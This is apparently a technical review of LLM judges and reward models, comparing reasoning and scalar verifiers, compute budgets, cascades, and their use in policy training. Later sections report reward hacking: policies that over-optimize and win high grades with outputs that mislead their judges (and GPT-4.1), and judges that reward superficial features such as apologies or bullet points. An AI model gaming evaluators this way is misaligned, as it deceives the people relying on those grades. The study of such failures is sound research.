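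The judge may overthink some cases, as the paper suggests, but some of the 127 spoiled verdicts could also be random errors, which voting over several long rationales would mostly remove.

### Judges that decide when to reason

If reasoning helps only in some cases, a judge could use its confidence to decide when to reason. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built such a judge in *CAMEL* from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The judge first picks answer A or B. A program then compares the log-probabilities of the two letters, and if they differ by less than 5, the judge writes a reflection and gives a second verdict. A difference of 5 means odds of about 148 to 1, so the judge skips the reflection only when it is nearly certain.

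A judge that has just chosen A could easily write a reflection that favors A. To prevent this, the team trained it on every pair twice, once with A forced as the opening verdict and once with B, and rewarded only the final verdict. Half of the opening verdicts were therefore wrong, and the judge had to learn to overturn them.

| CAMEL version | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
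| Never reflects | 90.5 | 74.8 | 65.2 |
| Reflects when unsure | 92.4 | 81.9 | 69.1 |
| Always reflects | 92.8 | 84.2 | 71.6 |

Reflecting only when unsure keeps about 70% of the average gain. Constant reflection adds 2.3 points on RewardBench and 9.4 on RM-Bench, so the benefit depends heavily on the test. A looser comparison with the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge, built on a DeepSeek reasoning model, shows the same pattern. Zhu and colleagues report that RM-R1 writes about 900 tokens per case on RewardBench and 1,100 on RM-Bench, and Chen and colleagues report scores of 90.9% and 83.9%. CAMEL's one-token verdicts score within half a point of RM-R1 on RewardBench but 9 points lower on RM-Bench.

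*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* uses a similar rule with two measures of confidence. At 8 billion parameters, its accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of always reasoning on all three benchmarks. It saved 39% of the tokens on RewardBench, 22% on RM-Bench and only 6% on JudgeBench, the hardest of the three.

The weakness of any such rule is that the judge can be confident and wrong. Across the three benchmarks, the judge in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* skipped reasoning on 5,687 cases and got 214 of them wrong. Reasoning would have corrected only 64 of those, and the judge would still have got the other 150 wrong.

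## What the compute buys under a fixed budget

A developer using best-of-N can use extra compute to generate more candidate answers or to judge each candidate more carefully. The number of candidates limits what any judge can achieve, because a judge can only pick a correct answer if the set contains one. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, 5 independent attempts include a correct solution 41% of the time, and 32 attempts include one 97% of the time. But a larger set also contains more wrong solutions that look right, so it may help little if the judge is weak.

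### The cost of 6.4 times fewer solutions

On the competition problems in MATH, the reasoning verifier that Zhang and colleagues trained needed only 5 solutions per problem to match a scalar classifier's best-of-32 result, or 6.4 times fewer. That figure excludes the compute used for judging, which included writing 32 rationales for each solution.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that solutions and rationales are each 500 tokens long, that the verifier reads each solution once, and that reading a token costs as much as writing one. A check then takes the classifier 500 tokens and the reasoning verifier 500 + 32 × 500 = 16,500. Writing the solution adds 500 tokens, so each candidate costs 1,000 tokens with the classifier and 17,000 with the reasoning verifier. For equal accuracy, the totals are

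$$32 \times 1{,}000 = 32{,}000 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 5 \times 17{,}000 = 85{,}000.$$

The reasoning verifier therefore uses about 2.7 times as much compute, despite needing far fewer solutions.

This assumes that the generator and the verifier cost the same per token. If a generator token costs $g$ times as much as a verifier token, the two methods cost the same when

$$6.4\,(500g + 500) = 500g + 16{,}500,$$

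which gives $g \approx 4.9$. Written judgments save compute if the generator costs more than about five times as much per token as the verifier. In this experiment, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the solutions and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model judged them. The generator may well have been the more expensive of the two, but Google has not published its size.

With only 8 votes, each candidate takes 5,000 tokens, and the reasoning verifier would use about 0.8 times the classifier's compute. If every token counts equally, the two use the same compute at between 10 and 11 votes. However, Zhang and colleagues measured the 6.4-fold saving with 32 votes. With fewer votes, the verifier would probably be less accurate and need more solutions, so the saving could be smaller.

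### Sampling more solutions without a verifier

A developer can also generate many solutions and take the most common final answer without using a judge, a method known as self-consistency. It counts the answers of different solutions, whereas a judge's votes are repeated verdicts on the same case. Self-consistency works because correct solutions tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes often lead to different ones.

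Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared self-consistency with generative verification at equal compute. The same language model, or a fine-tuned copy of it, wrote both the solutions and the judgments. With $S$ solutions and $V$ judgments of each, they measured the cost as

$$C = S\,(1 + \lambda V),$$

where $\lambda$ is the length of a judgment divided by the length of a solution. One unit is the cost of writing one solution, and the formula ignores the cost of reading.

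The main experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, with a judge fine-tuned on rationales from GPT-4o. With 32 judgments per solution, best-of-N matched self-consistency with a quarter as many solutions. But each judgment could be twice as long as a solution, so at that length, generating a solution and judging it 32 times takes 65 times as much compute as generating it alone. Best-of-N would therefore use about 16 times as much compute as self-consistency, even with a quarter as many solutions. Across all the tested combinations of $S$ solutions and $V$ judgments per solution, generative verification needed at least 8 times as much compute to match self-consistency.

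Other models and tests showed a similar pattern. AIME is a difficult high-school mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Compute is given as a multiple of what self-consistency used.

| Model and judge | Test | Compute to match self-consistency | Reported gain | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned judge | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
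| Qwen 7B, fine-tuned judge | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned judge | AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double | 256× |
| Llama 70B, prompted judge | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama 70B, prompted judge | GPQA-Diamond | Not stated | 2.5% | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted judge | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

The evidence that self-consistency is more compute-efficient at low budgets is fairly strong, because it holds across four models and several tests. The gains at high budgets are less certain. The evaluation used 128 problems from MATH and 64 from GPQA-Diamond, so gains of 1.7% and 2.5% amount to about two problems each.

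Self-consistency stops improving at around 128 solutions. If the most common answer is wrong, more samples only make it a clearer winner, just as extra votes reinforce a judge's systematic errors. A verifier can still pick a correct answer that only a few solutions reached, which helps most on hard problems. On the most difficult level of MATH, selecting solutions with the fine-tuned Llama judge solved up to 30% more problems, in relative terms, than self-consistency.

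The comparison may slightly understate how well the generative judge can do, because best-of-N ignores how many solutions reach the same answer. Zhang and colleagues found that combining a verifier's scores with self-consistency worked better than self-consistency alone.

The crossover point also depends on the judge. The fine-tuned Llama judge needed as little as one-sixteenth of the compute that a prompted version of the same model needed to reach the same accuracy. Good results usually took at least 32 judgments per solution, which Singhi and colleagues interpret as a sign that single judgments are noisy. A more accurate judge would need fewer. QwQ-32B, a model from early 2025 and the only reasoning model in the comparison, needed the smallest increase in compute to beat self-consistency.

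Once a budget is large enough for judging to be worthwhile, the developer has to divide it. Singhi and colleagues found the best number of solutions and of judgments at each budget, then fitted a curve to each:

$$S_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.57}, \qquad V_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.39}.$$

With ten times the compute budget, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model should generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and judge each about 2.5 times as often. The best numbers of solutions and judgments per solution grow as powers of the budget, with respective exponents of 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen 7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama 70B. The paper recommends increasing solutions 1.5 to 2 times faster than judgments, which is roughly the ratio of the exponents. The exponents don't give starting numbers, but the paper provides one example. At a budget worth 256 solutions, 8 judgments per solution worked better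 than 4, which by the compute formula means generating about 15 solutions instead of 28.

### A small scalar verifier combined with self-consistency

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* for spending almost the whole budget on generating solutions, then scoring them with a small scalar model. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on mathematics problems with the Bradley-Terry loss. It reads only the final write-up of a solution, not the long private reasoning before it.

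They combined its scores with self-consistency in two ways. Weighted self-consistency adds up the scores of all solutions that give the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Pessimistic verification takes the average score for each answer and subtracts a penalty that is larger when few solutions support it:

$$\text{value}(a) = \bar{r}_a - \alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a + 1}.$$

Here $\bar{r}_a$ is the average score of the $n_a$ solutions with answer $a$, and $N$ is the total number of solutions. The team set $\alpha$ to 0.5.

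The methods can pick different answers to the problem of Tim's cable bill, where the right answer is $34. Suppose a model writes eight solutions. Four give $42, with scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Three give $34, with scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and one gives $50, with a score of 0.9. Self-consistency picks $42 because it is the most common answer, and best-of-N picks $50 because it has the highest single score. Weighted self-consistency picks $34 because its scores have the highest total, 2.1 against 1.3 for $42 and 0.9 for $50. Pessimistic verification also picks $34, with a value of 0.44 against 0.12 for $42 and 0.38 for $50.

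The table gives the percentage of problems solved when a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, wrote 32 solutions to each problem.

| Selection method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Self-consistency | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-32 with scalar scores | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
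| Weighted self-consistency | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

On its own, the scalar verifier did worse than self-consistency on all three mathematics tests. It gained little from larger sets of solutions, and its accuracy sometimes fell, because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong solution with a very high score. Combined with self-consistency, the same scores added between 0.5 and 2.5 points. These gains are small, but scoring 32 solutions added only 2% to the number of arithmetic operations used to generate them.

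For comparison, the team used Heimdall, a generative verifier built on the same 32-billion-parameter model that wrote the solutions. Judging each solution once took over 50% more operations than writing it, so the earlier assumption that a rationale is as long as a solution, if anything, understated the compute that generative verification needs. Heimdall used pessimistic verification to combine its scores with self-consistency.

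With one written judgment per solution, Heimdall did worse than the scalar combination at equal compute for every number of solutions up to 128. Its best setting, two judgments per solution, overtook the scalar combination at about $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations per problem. At that point the two methods did equally well, Heimdall with about 9 solutions and the scalar combination with about 34, based on the average compute figures in the paper.

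Much of the difference in compute comes from model size. Heimdall has about 21 times as many parameters as the scalar verifier, and one Heimdall judgment takes about 76 times as many operations as one scalar score. A scalar verifier as large as Heimdall would therefore use less than a third as much compute per solution as Heimdall, but that amount would no longer be negligible. The experiment shows that a small scalar verifier is worth the compute it uses, but not how scalar and generative verifiers of equal size compare.

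Zhang and colleagues also compared scalar and generative verifiers when both used weighted self-consistency. The generative verifier needed 2.5 times fewer solutions, rather than 6.4 times fewer. Under the earlier illustration's assumptions, it would use 6.8 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy with 32 votes. To break even, the generator would have to use about 20 times as much compute per token as the verifier, or the verifier would have to keep the same saving with only three votes. Much of the apparent advantage of written judgments in best-of-N may come from avoiding wrong solutions that score highly, which counting answers also does with almost no extra compute.

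Self-consistency requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. Two good condolence letters will not be identical, so there is no most common answer to pick. For open-ended writing, the alternative that uses less compute than written judgments is a scalar reward model on its own, but these experiments don't compare the two on that kind of task.

### Tokens, operations and waiting time

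Ratios of output tokens can exaggerate the difference in compute. On RewardBench, a one-token verdict from CAMEL, a 14-billion-parameter judge built by Zhu and colleagues, replaces about 900 tokens from the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge. But both judges also have to read the two answers. If each answer is 500 tokens long and reading a token takes as much compute as writing one, the totals are 1,001 tokens for CAMEL and about 1,900 for RM-R1. After adjusting for model size, RM-R1 uses about four times as much compute as CAMEL.

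The difference in waiting time is often larger, because a judge writes its tokens one after another. Montgomery and colleagues measured waiting times on AIME 2025 problems with a single Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Number of solutions | Writing the solutions | Scalar scores | Two written judgments of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 | 0.05 | 552 |
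| 4 | 288 | 0.21 | 657 |
| 8 | 448 | 0.42 | 993 |
| 32 | 1,434 | 1.66 | 3,424 |
| 128 | 5,514 | 6.65 | 13,161 |

Scoring 32 solutions with the scalar verifier took 0.1% as long as writing them, although it used 2% as many operations. Writing two judgments of each solution took more than twice as long as writing the solutions.

The paper claims that the scalar combination solves up to 15.3% more AIME 2025 problems than generative verification in the same time. That gap occurs at a limit of 13.8 minutes, which is how long it takes to write one solution and have Heimdall judge it twice (825 seconds in the table). Heimdall therefore has only one candidate, while the scalar method can write and score 16 in the same time. At 15.7 minutes, Heimdall can judge about four candidates, and the gap falls to 2.8%. Beyond 22.5 minutes, generative verification does better.

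These times also depend on having one processor. Writing four solutions takes hardly longer than writing one because the processor works on them together. With enough processors to run everything in parallel, a user would wait about 14 minutes for solutions and written judgments, or about 5 minutes with scalar scores, regardless of the number of candidates. Total compute would still grow with every solution and judgment.

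### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A cascade uses a cheap judge on every case and passes only the uncertain ones to an expensive judge. Liu and colleagues suggest this arrangement, in their survey of reward models for reasoning, for systems that process many cases. If a cheap judgment costs $c$, an expensive one costs $C$, and the cheap judge passes on a fraction $f$ of cases, the average cost is

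$$c + fC.$$

Suppose the low-compute judge uses 1 unit of compute per case and the high-compute judge uses 20. A cascade that runs the low-compute judge on every case and passes a quarter of them on to the high-compute judge uses 6 units per case on average, compared with 20 for using the high-compute judge every time. The gain in accuracy is the fraction of cases passed on, $f$, times the high-compute judge's advantage on those cases. It therefore depends on how well the cascade finds cases where the high-compute judge does better.

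Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built a cascade from two separate models. The low-compute judge has 8 billion parameters and a scalar head, and it reads both answers together. They trained it on about 6,800 preference pairs from HelpSteer2. The high-compute judge is DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model that they did not train further for judging.

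A judge can be uncertain for two reasons. The two answers may be about equally good, so that people would disagree too, or the case may be unlike anything in the training data. Xu and colleagues argue that a stronger judge helps mainly with unfamiliar cases. They therefore measure how far a case is from the training data:

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\, \phi^{\top} \Sigma\, \phi}.$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of features computed from the model's hidden state, $\Sigma$ is a matrix calculated from the training pairs, and $\lambda$ sets the scale. The value of $u$ stays near 1 for features that the training data covered well and rises for those it covered poorly. If $u$ exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1.

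They compared this rule with passing on the same number of pairs at random. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the time is for the uncertainty rule.

| Benchmark | Share passed on | Passed on by uncertainty | Passed on at random | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3 | 87.3 | 107 |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 | 245 |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 | 540 |
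| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 609 |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3 | 92.3 | 1,113 |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0 | 68.0 | 518 |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 | 1,113 |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 | 2,200 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 | 3,007 |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1 | 88.1 | 5,642 |

The uncertainty rule beats random choice at every setting. On RewardBench, forwarding a quarter of the pairs gives about two thirds of the gain from forwarding all of them. On RM-Bench, forwarding a similar share gives only 43% of the gain.

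The RM-Bench results imply that the first judge in the cascade made many of its mistakes on pairs where it seemed certain. Sending 26.7% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised the score by 8.6 points, so DeepSeek-R1 was about 32 points more accurate than the first judge on those pairs. Sending the rest would have added another 11.5 points, so DeepSeek-R1 was also about 16 points more accurate on the pairs the first judge kept. These estimates are rough because the benchmark weights sections of different sizes equally. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, the cascade scored 56.9% at this setting and DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 78.9%. A judge that has learned to prefer long or heavily formatted answers can choose wrongly on a familiar-looking pair without showing any uncertainty.

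A cascade can also score higher than either of its models alone. In RewardBench's chat section, the lower-compute judge scored 95.8% alone and DeepSeek-R1 scored 95.5%, while the cascade scored 98.3% when it sent 42.5% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1. This can happen if each model is more accurate than the other on the pairs it judges.

DeepSeek-R1 took longer to judge the uncertain pairs than random ones. When 26.7% of RM-Bench pairs are passed on, the advantage of choosing uncertain pairs shrinks from about 3 points at an equal number of calls to about 2 at equal time. However, these times are a poor measure of compute, because DeepSeek-R1 ran on a remote service that handled 200 requests a minute. At that rate, the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench needed at least 15 minutes regardless of the service's hardware.

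Before building a cascade, a developer should check whether a better low-compute judge is available. Skywork's best scalar model has the same Llama backbone as the low-compute judge used here, and it scores 92.8% on RM-Bench, higher than DeepSeek-R1 scored in this experiment.

CAMEL puts both stages of the cascade in one model. It measures confidence by the gap between the log-probabilities of its two possible verdicts. This gap doesn't separate unfamiliar cases from close calls, so CAMEL may generate reflections for pairs that people would also disagree about. The gap is still useful, because Zhu and colleagues found that the base model's accuracy rose steadily with it on all three of CAMEL's training datasets.

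When CAMEL reflected on all 2,985 RewardBench pairs, corrections outnumbered new mistakes by 77, or about one net correction for every 39 reflections. On RM-Bench's 11,943 pairs, the difference was 1,233, or about one for every 10. A developer who pays by the token might accept the RM-Bench rate but not the RewardBench rate.

The version that always reflects averages 82.9% accuracy over three benchmarks, which is the paper's headline figure. The version that reflects only when unsure averages 81.1%. Zhu and colleagues say this second version is more accurate than RM-R1 on both RewardBench and RM-Bench while generating far fewer tokens. But on RM-Bench it scored 2 points lower than the best RM-R1 result reported elsewhere.

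CAMEL's quick verdicts may also be worse than they need to be, because its reinforcement learning forces the opening verdict and rewards only what follows. Another version, trained without forced openings, scored 83.5% on RM-Bench without any reflection, compared with 74.8% for CAMEL's quick verdicts and 81.9% for CAMEL with selective reflection. It did need reflection on JudgeBench, where its score rose from 62.9% to 74.2%. When it always reflected, it averaged 82.7%, almost the same as CAMEL's 82.9%, so forcing the opening verdict added very little accuracy, although the paper calls it crucial.

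Training also lowered CAMEL's confidence, so a threshold chosen before training would send more cases to reflection afterwards. A developer should set the threshold on the finished judge, using labeled cases like those it will judge. The team's default threshold kept over 80% of the benefit of reflection on RewardBench but only about 60% on JudgeBench.

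## Using written judgments to train a policy

A policy trained against a judge learns to write more of whatever the judge overrates, so the judge soon has to score more of the answers it gets wrong. A benchmark can't reproduce this because its answers are the same for every judge.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing an apology. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers contain a needless apology. About 2% of answer pairs then include one, so the flaw can cost at most 2 points of benchmark accuracy. In training it can do far more harm. The usual objective, reward minus a Kullback-Leibler penalty, has a known best solution:

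$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

An undeserved bonus of $\delta$ therefore multiplies the odds of an answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the odds of an apology rise 148-fold, from 1:99 to about 3:2, so 60% of answers contain an apology. Real training moves toward this solution but stops short of it. A larger $\beta$ would limit both the damage and genuine improvements in the same way.

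Over-optimization is the stage of training when the reward keeps rising while quality falls. Detecting it requires a measure of quality other than the reward, and having people rate every version of a policy would cost too much. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes the work of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who used a stronger reward model's scores as a stand-in for true quality. Later studies follow the same plan, using a reference judge to label the training data for smaller judges and then to rate the policies those judges train.

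Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to write short stories, using a reasoning judge of the same size. Between training steps 320 and 460, the policy's Elo rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971, while its Elo rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 501. The two judges' scales are separate. On an Elo scale, a lead of $d$ points means odds of $10^{d/400}$ to 1, so the 302-point drop means the reference judge would prefer the policy's stories from step 320 to those from step 460 about 85% of the time.

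### Benchmark accuracy and training value

More accurate reward models don't reliably train better policies. *HelpSteer3-Preference* trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model separately with each of three scalar reward models. The table gives each reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's scores on two sets of difficult user requests. Before this training, the Llama model scored 62.4 and 52.5 on those sets.

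| Scalar reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Policy on Arena Hard | Policy on WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on English pairs | 79.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 | 60.0 |
| Trained on pairs in other languages | 82.4 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 55.5 |
| Older NVIDIA model | 70.7 | 66.9 | 80.7 | 58.9 |

The reward model with the best RM-Bench score produced the weakest policy, well behind the policy from a reward model that scored almost 12 points lower. The reward model with the best JudgeBench score did produce the best policy, but JudgeBench ranks the other two in the wrong order. The prompts may explain part of the result, since each policy was trained on the same prompts as its reward model, and the non-English prompts are less like the test questions. The English reward model also favors long answers. If the language models that grade these tests do too, its policy's score of 87.0 overstates how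 much the policy improved.

The same gap exists in video generation. *SoliReward* (2025) compares two reward models with similar accuracy. The one that was also trained on tied pairs produced a better video model, apparently because it gave less extreme rewards to the top-ranked videos.

Raychev and colleagues show how judges with equal error rates can have different effects. They train policies with DPO. Let $\Delta$ be the policy's log-probability margin for the better answer, measured relative to the frozen copy. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ if the judge picks the better answer and $-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ if it picks the worse one. Subtracting the two gradients gives

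$$\nabla \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla \ell_{\text{right}} = \beta\, \nabla \Delta.$$

Each wrong verdict pushes the policy in a direction that depends on how the two answers differ. If a judge errs on unrelated pairs, these pushes largely cancel, but if it errs whenever the worse answer is longer, they add up and make the policy's answers longer. A benchmark counts both kinds of error equally. Nobody has yet measured how much of the gap this difference explains.

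### Judges that imitate the reference judge's reasoning

Liu and colleagues at Meta tested whether reasoning judges are more reliable than answer-only judges when used to train a policy. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It graded about 164,000 answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and the team trained Qwen3 models to give the same grades.

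The answer-only judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned from the grades alone. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning (distillation) and then went through GRPO. In GRPO, a judge that gave the grade $\hat{s}$ when the reference grade was $s$ received a reward of $1 - (\hat{s}-s)^2/81$, so small errors reduced the reward only slightly. GRPO helped mostly by reducing malformed judgments from 5–10% to under 1%.

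The judges were then used to train three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps. By the end, most of the policies received nearly the top grade from their own judge, but the reference judge's grades were very different. Every policy trained with an answer-only judge eventually over-optimized. Using a larger judge raised the peak in the reference grade and delayed the decline, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. Policies trained with the distilled 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges kept improving, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

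The team read the highly graded answers and found that the policies had earned these grades with outputs that misled the judges. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, was also misled. As the judge for the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, it gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy 89.6%, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's much more capable o3. Rewording the instructions to gpt-oss-120b did not solve the problem.

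The experiment still shows which judges passed on the reference judge's preferences to a policy, including its weaknesses. The table gives each judge's agreement with the reference judge on fixed data (100 is perfect and 0 is chance), the average length of its reasoning where reported, and how the reference judge rated the resulting policies.

| Judge | Agreement | Reasoning tokens | Policies under the reference judge |
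|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14 billion | 87.8 | None | Over-optimized |
| Same, with written grading criteria | 89.7 | None | Over-optimized |
| Reinforcement learning only, 4 billion | 85.1 | Not stated | Over-optimized |
| Reinforcement learning only, 8 billion | 86.0 | Not stated | Over-optimized |
| Distilled, 8 billion, low effort | 79.9 | 43 | Over-optimized |
| Distilled, 8 billion, medium effort | 86.0 | 200 | Better than low effort, worse than high |
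| Distilled, 8 billion, high effort | 89.3 | 982 | High ratings |
| Distilled, 4 billion, high effort | 85.9 | Not stated | High ratings |

A judge's agreement on fixed data barely predicts the result in the last column. The policy trained with the distilled 4-billion-parameter judge succeeded, although that judge's agreement was 85.9, while the policy trained with the answer-only judge with written criteria failed, although that judge scored 89.7. The distilled judge and the 4-billion-parameter judge trained by reinforcement learning alone differ by less than a point in agreement, but only the distilled judge produced a successful policy.

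More reasoning helped at every step from 43 to 982 tokens. But the reference judge produced all its grades at its high-effort setting, so the high-effort judge also imitated the reasoning behind those grades. The others imitated shorter reasoning that reached the same grades. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of reasoning longer from the effect of imitating the reference judge more closely.

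Fine-tuning the judge also mattered. Qwen3-4B, used as a reasoning judge without fine-tuning, soon gave high grades to the policies trained with it, but those policies showed only limited improvement under the reference judge.

Reasoning judges take a lot of compute to run in training. Liu and colleagues used 32 Nvidia A100 processors for the policy and another 32 for the judge, and 1,200 steps took about 120 hours. That comes to about 7,680 processor-hours, half of them for judging. By the paper's figures, building a reasoning judge took roughly 800 to 1,500 processor-hours, so running it to train one policy took more compute than building it. A smaller trial with pairwise judges took about six times as long on the same hardware and had the same outcome. The policy trained with the answer-only judge over-optimized, and the one trained with the reasoning judge again earned high ratings by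 misleading the judges.

### The opposite result in creative writing

Raychev and colleagues ran a similar comparison on short stories and found that training with answer-only judges usually produced the better policy. They used the judges from their accuracy tests, including the 32-billion-parameter answer-only reference judge trained on Reddit votes.

The policies are trained with online DPO. At each step, the current policy writes two stories for each prompt, and the judge compares them in both orders. If the two verdicts cancel out, the pair is discarded. Otherwise, the policy is trained to favor the winner. Every ten steps, the policy writes stories for a fixed set of prompts, and the reference judge compares these stories to produce the Elo ratings.

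The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed data, but policies trained with the answer-only judges did better in seven of eight matched settings. The table compares the best version of each policy. A positive gap favors the answer-only judge, and the last column converts the gap into the share of comparisons in which the reference judge would prefer the policy trained with the answer-only judge.

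| Policy size | Judge size | Elo gap (95% interval) | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 (−134 to 49) | 45% |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 (43 to 176) | 66% |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 (−32 to 104) | 56% |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 (104 to 239) | 70% |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 (49 to 241) | 69% |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 (−67 to 143) | 56% |
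| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 (128 to 488) | 82% |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 (158 to 573) | 85% |

Five of the eight intervals are entirely above zero. However, the intervals reflect only the uncertainty in the recorded comparisons. Each setting has one training run per judge, so a second run could change some of the gaps.

Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the other policies. The larger policies peaked sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, while the two smaller policies were still near their best when training ended. A more capable policy may find a judge's weak points faster, which would explain why the 8-billion-parameter policy shows the biggest gap.

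A separate experiment trained policies using versions of one 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge saved at different stages of the judge's training. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better policy than the 300-step version. This is one comparison with a shorter training run, but it suggests saving several versions of a judge and trying others besides the most accurate one.

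All these ratings depend on one reference judge. As a check, the team had a larger Qwen3 model, also answer-only, compare 80 pairs of stories from the best policies in two settings. It preferred the story from the policy trained with the answer-only judge in 42 pairs (17 of 40 with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 with 14-billion-parameter ones). The team calls this inconclusive because the 95% interval for the win rate runs from 42% to 63%. The Elo gaps for those two settings predict about 60 wins out of 80, so the second judge probably favored that policy less strongly than the reference judge did, if it favored it at all.

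A policy could also earn a high rating from the reference judge while writing repetitive stories. When the policy and judge had 4 billion parameters each, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained with the answer-only judge began with the same line.

### What could reconcile the two studies

The studies differ in nearly every part of their design.

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
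|---|---|---|
| Task | General requests | Short stories |
| Reference judge | Reasons before its verdict | Answer-only |
| Training of reasoning judges | Distillation, then GRPO | GRPO alone |
| Judging | Mostly pointwise | Pairwise |
| Policy training | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |
| Format with higher-rated policies | Reasoning | Answer-only, in 7 of 8 settings |

The training of the reasoning judges has the best evidence behind it. Reinforcement learning alone, the recipe Raychev and colleagues used, also failed when Liu and colleagues tried it. Raychev and colleagues could hardly have used Liu and colleagues' distillation recipe, because their reference judge gave only answers and wrote no reasoning to imitate.

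Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, add a third case. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, each with a different reasoning judge. One was the 32-billion-parameter judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*, trained with GRPO on verdicts alone, and the other was Qwen3-14B with no extra training as a judge. The two judges scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. Rewards rose steadily for both policies, but the one trained with Qwen3-14B improved on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the other's average score collapsed.

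The judges did differ in how often they reached the right verdict for a wrong reason. Gemini 3 Pro compared their rationales on HelpSteer3 pairs with reference rationales. It rejected the reasoning behind 59% of the specialized judge's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. In one of the paper's examples, a user is upset after freezing during a presentation. The judge rightly prefers the kinder reply, but only because that reply uses bullet points. A policy trained with such a judge can get more reward for adding bullet points than for being kind.

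Comparing two judges of different sizes can't establish the cause. But Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B themselves, using reinforcement learning on verdicts alone, and its rate of wrong reasons on the same pairs rose from 40% to 47%. When they rewarded a correct verdict only if the rationale also matched the reference, the rate fell to 29%, and they report that policies trained with the resulting judges were consistently better. Verdict-only training barely changed the rate in an 8-billion-parameter model, so the harm may depend on the model.

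This explains why reasoning judges could lose their advantage, but not why answer-only judges did so well with stories after failing with general requests. Shorter training may be part of the reason. It lasted 460 steps, with smaller batches than Liu and colleagues used, so the policies trained with answer-only judges may not yet have reached their steepest decline.

Another possibility is that the reference judge favors policies trained by judges that share its format. Reasoning judges won when the reference was gpt-oss-120b, which reasons, and answer-only judges won in the story-writing study, where the reference was answer-only. This is an inference from comparing the two studies, and neither tested it. Raychev and colleagues raise the related hypothesis that, on unfamiliar stories, fine-tuned judges may fall back on the preferences of the models they started from, and that the answer-only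 judges may share more of those preferences with the answer-only reference.

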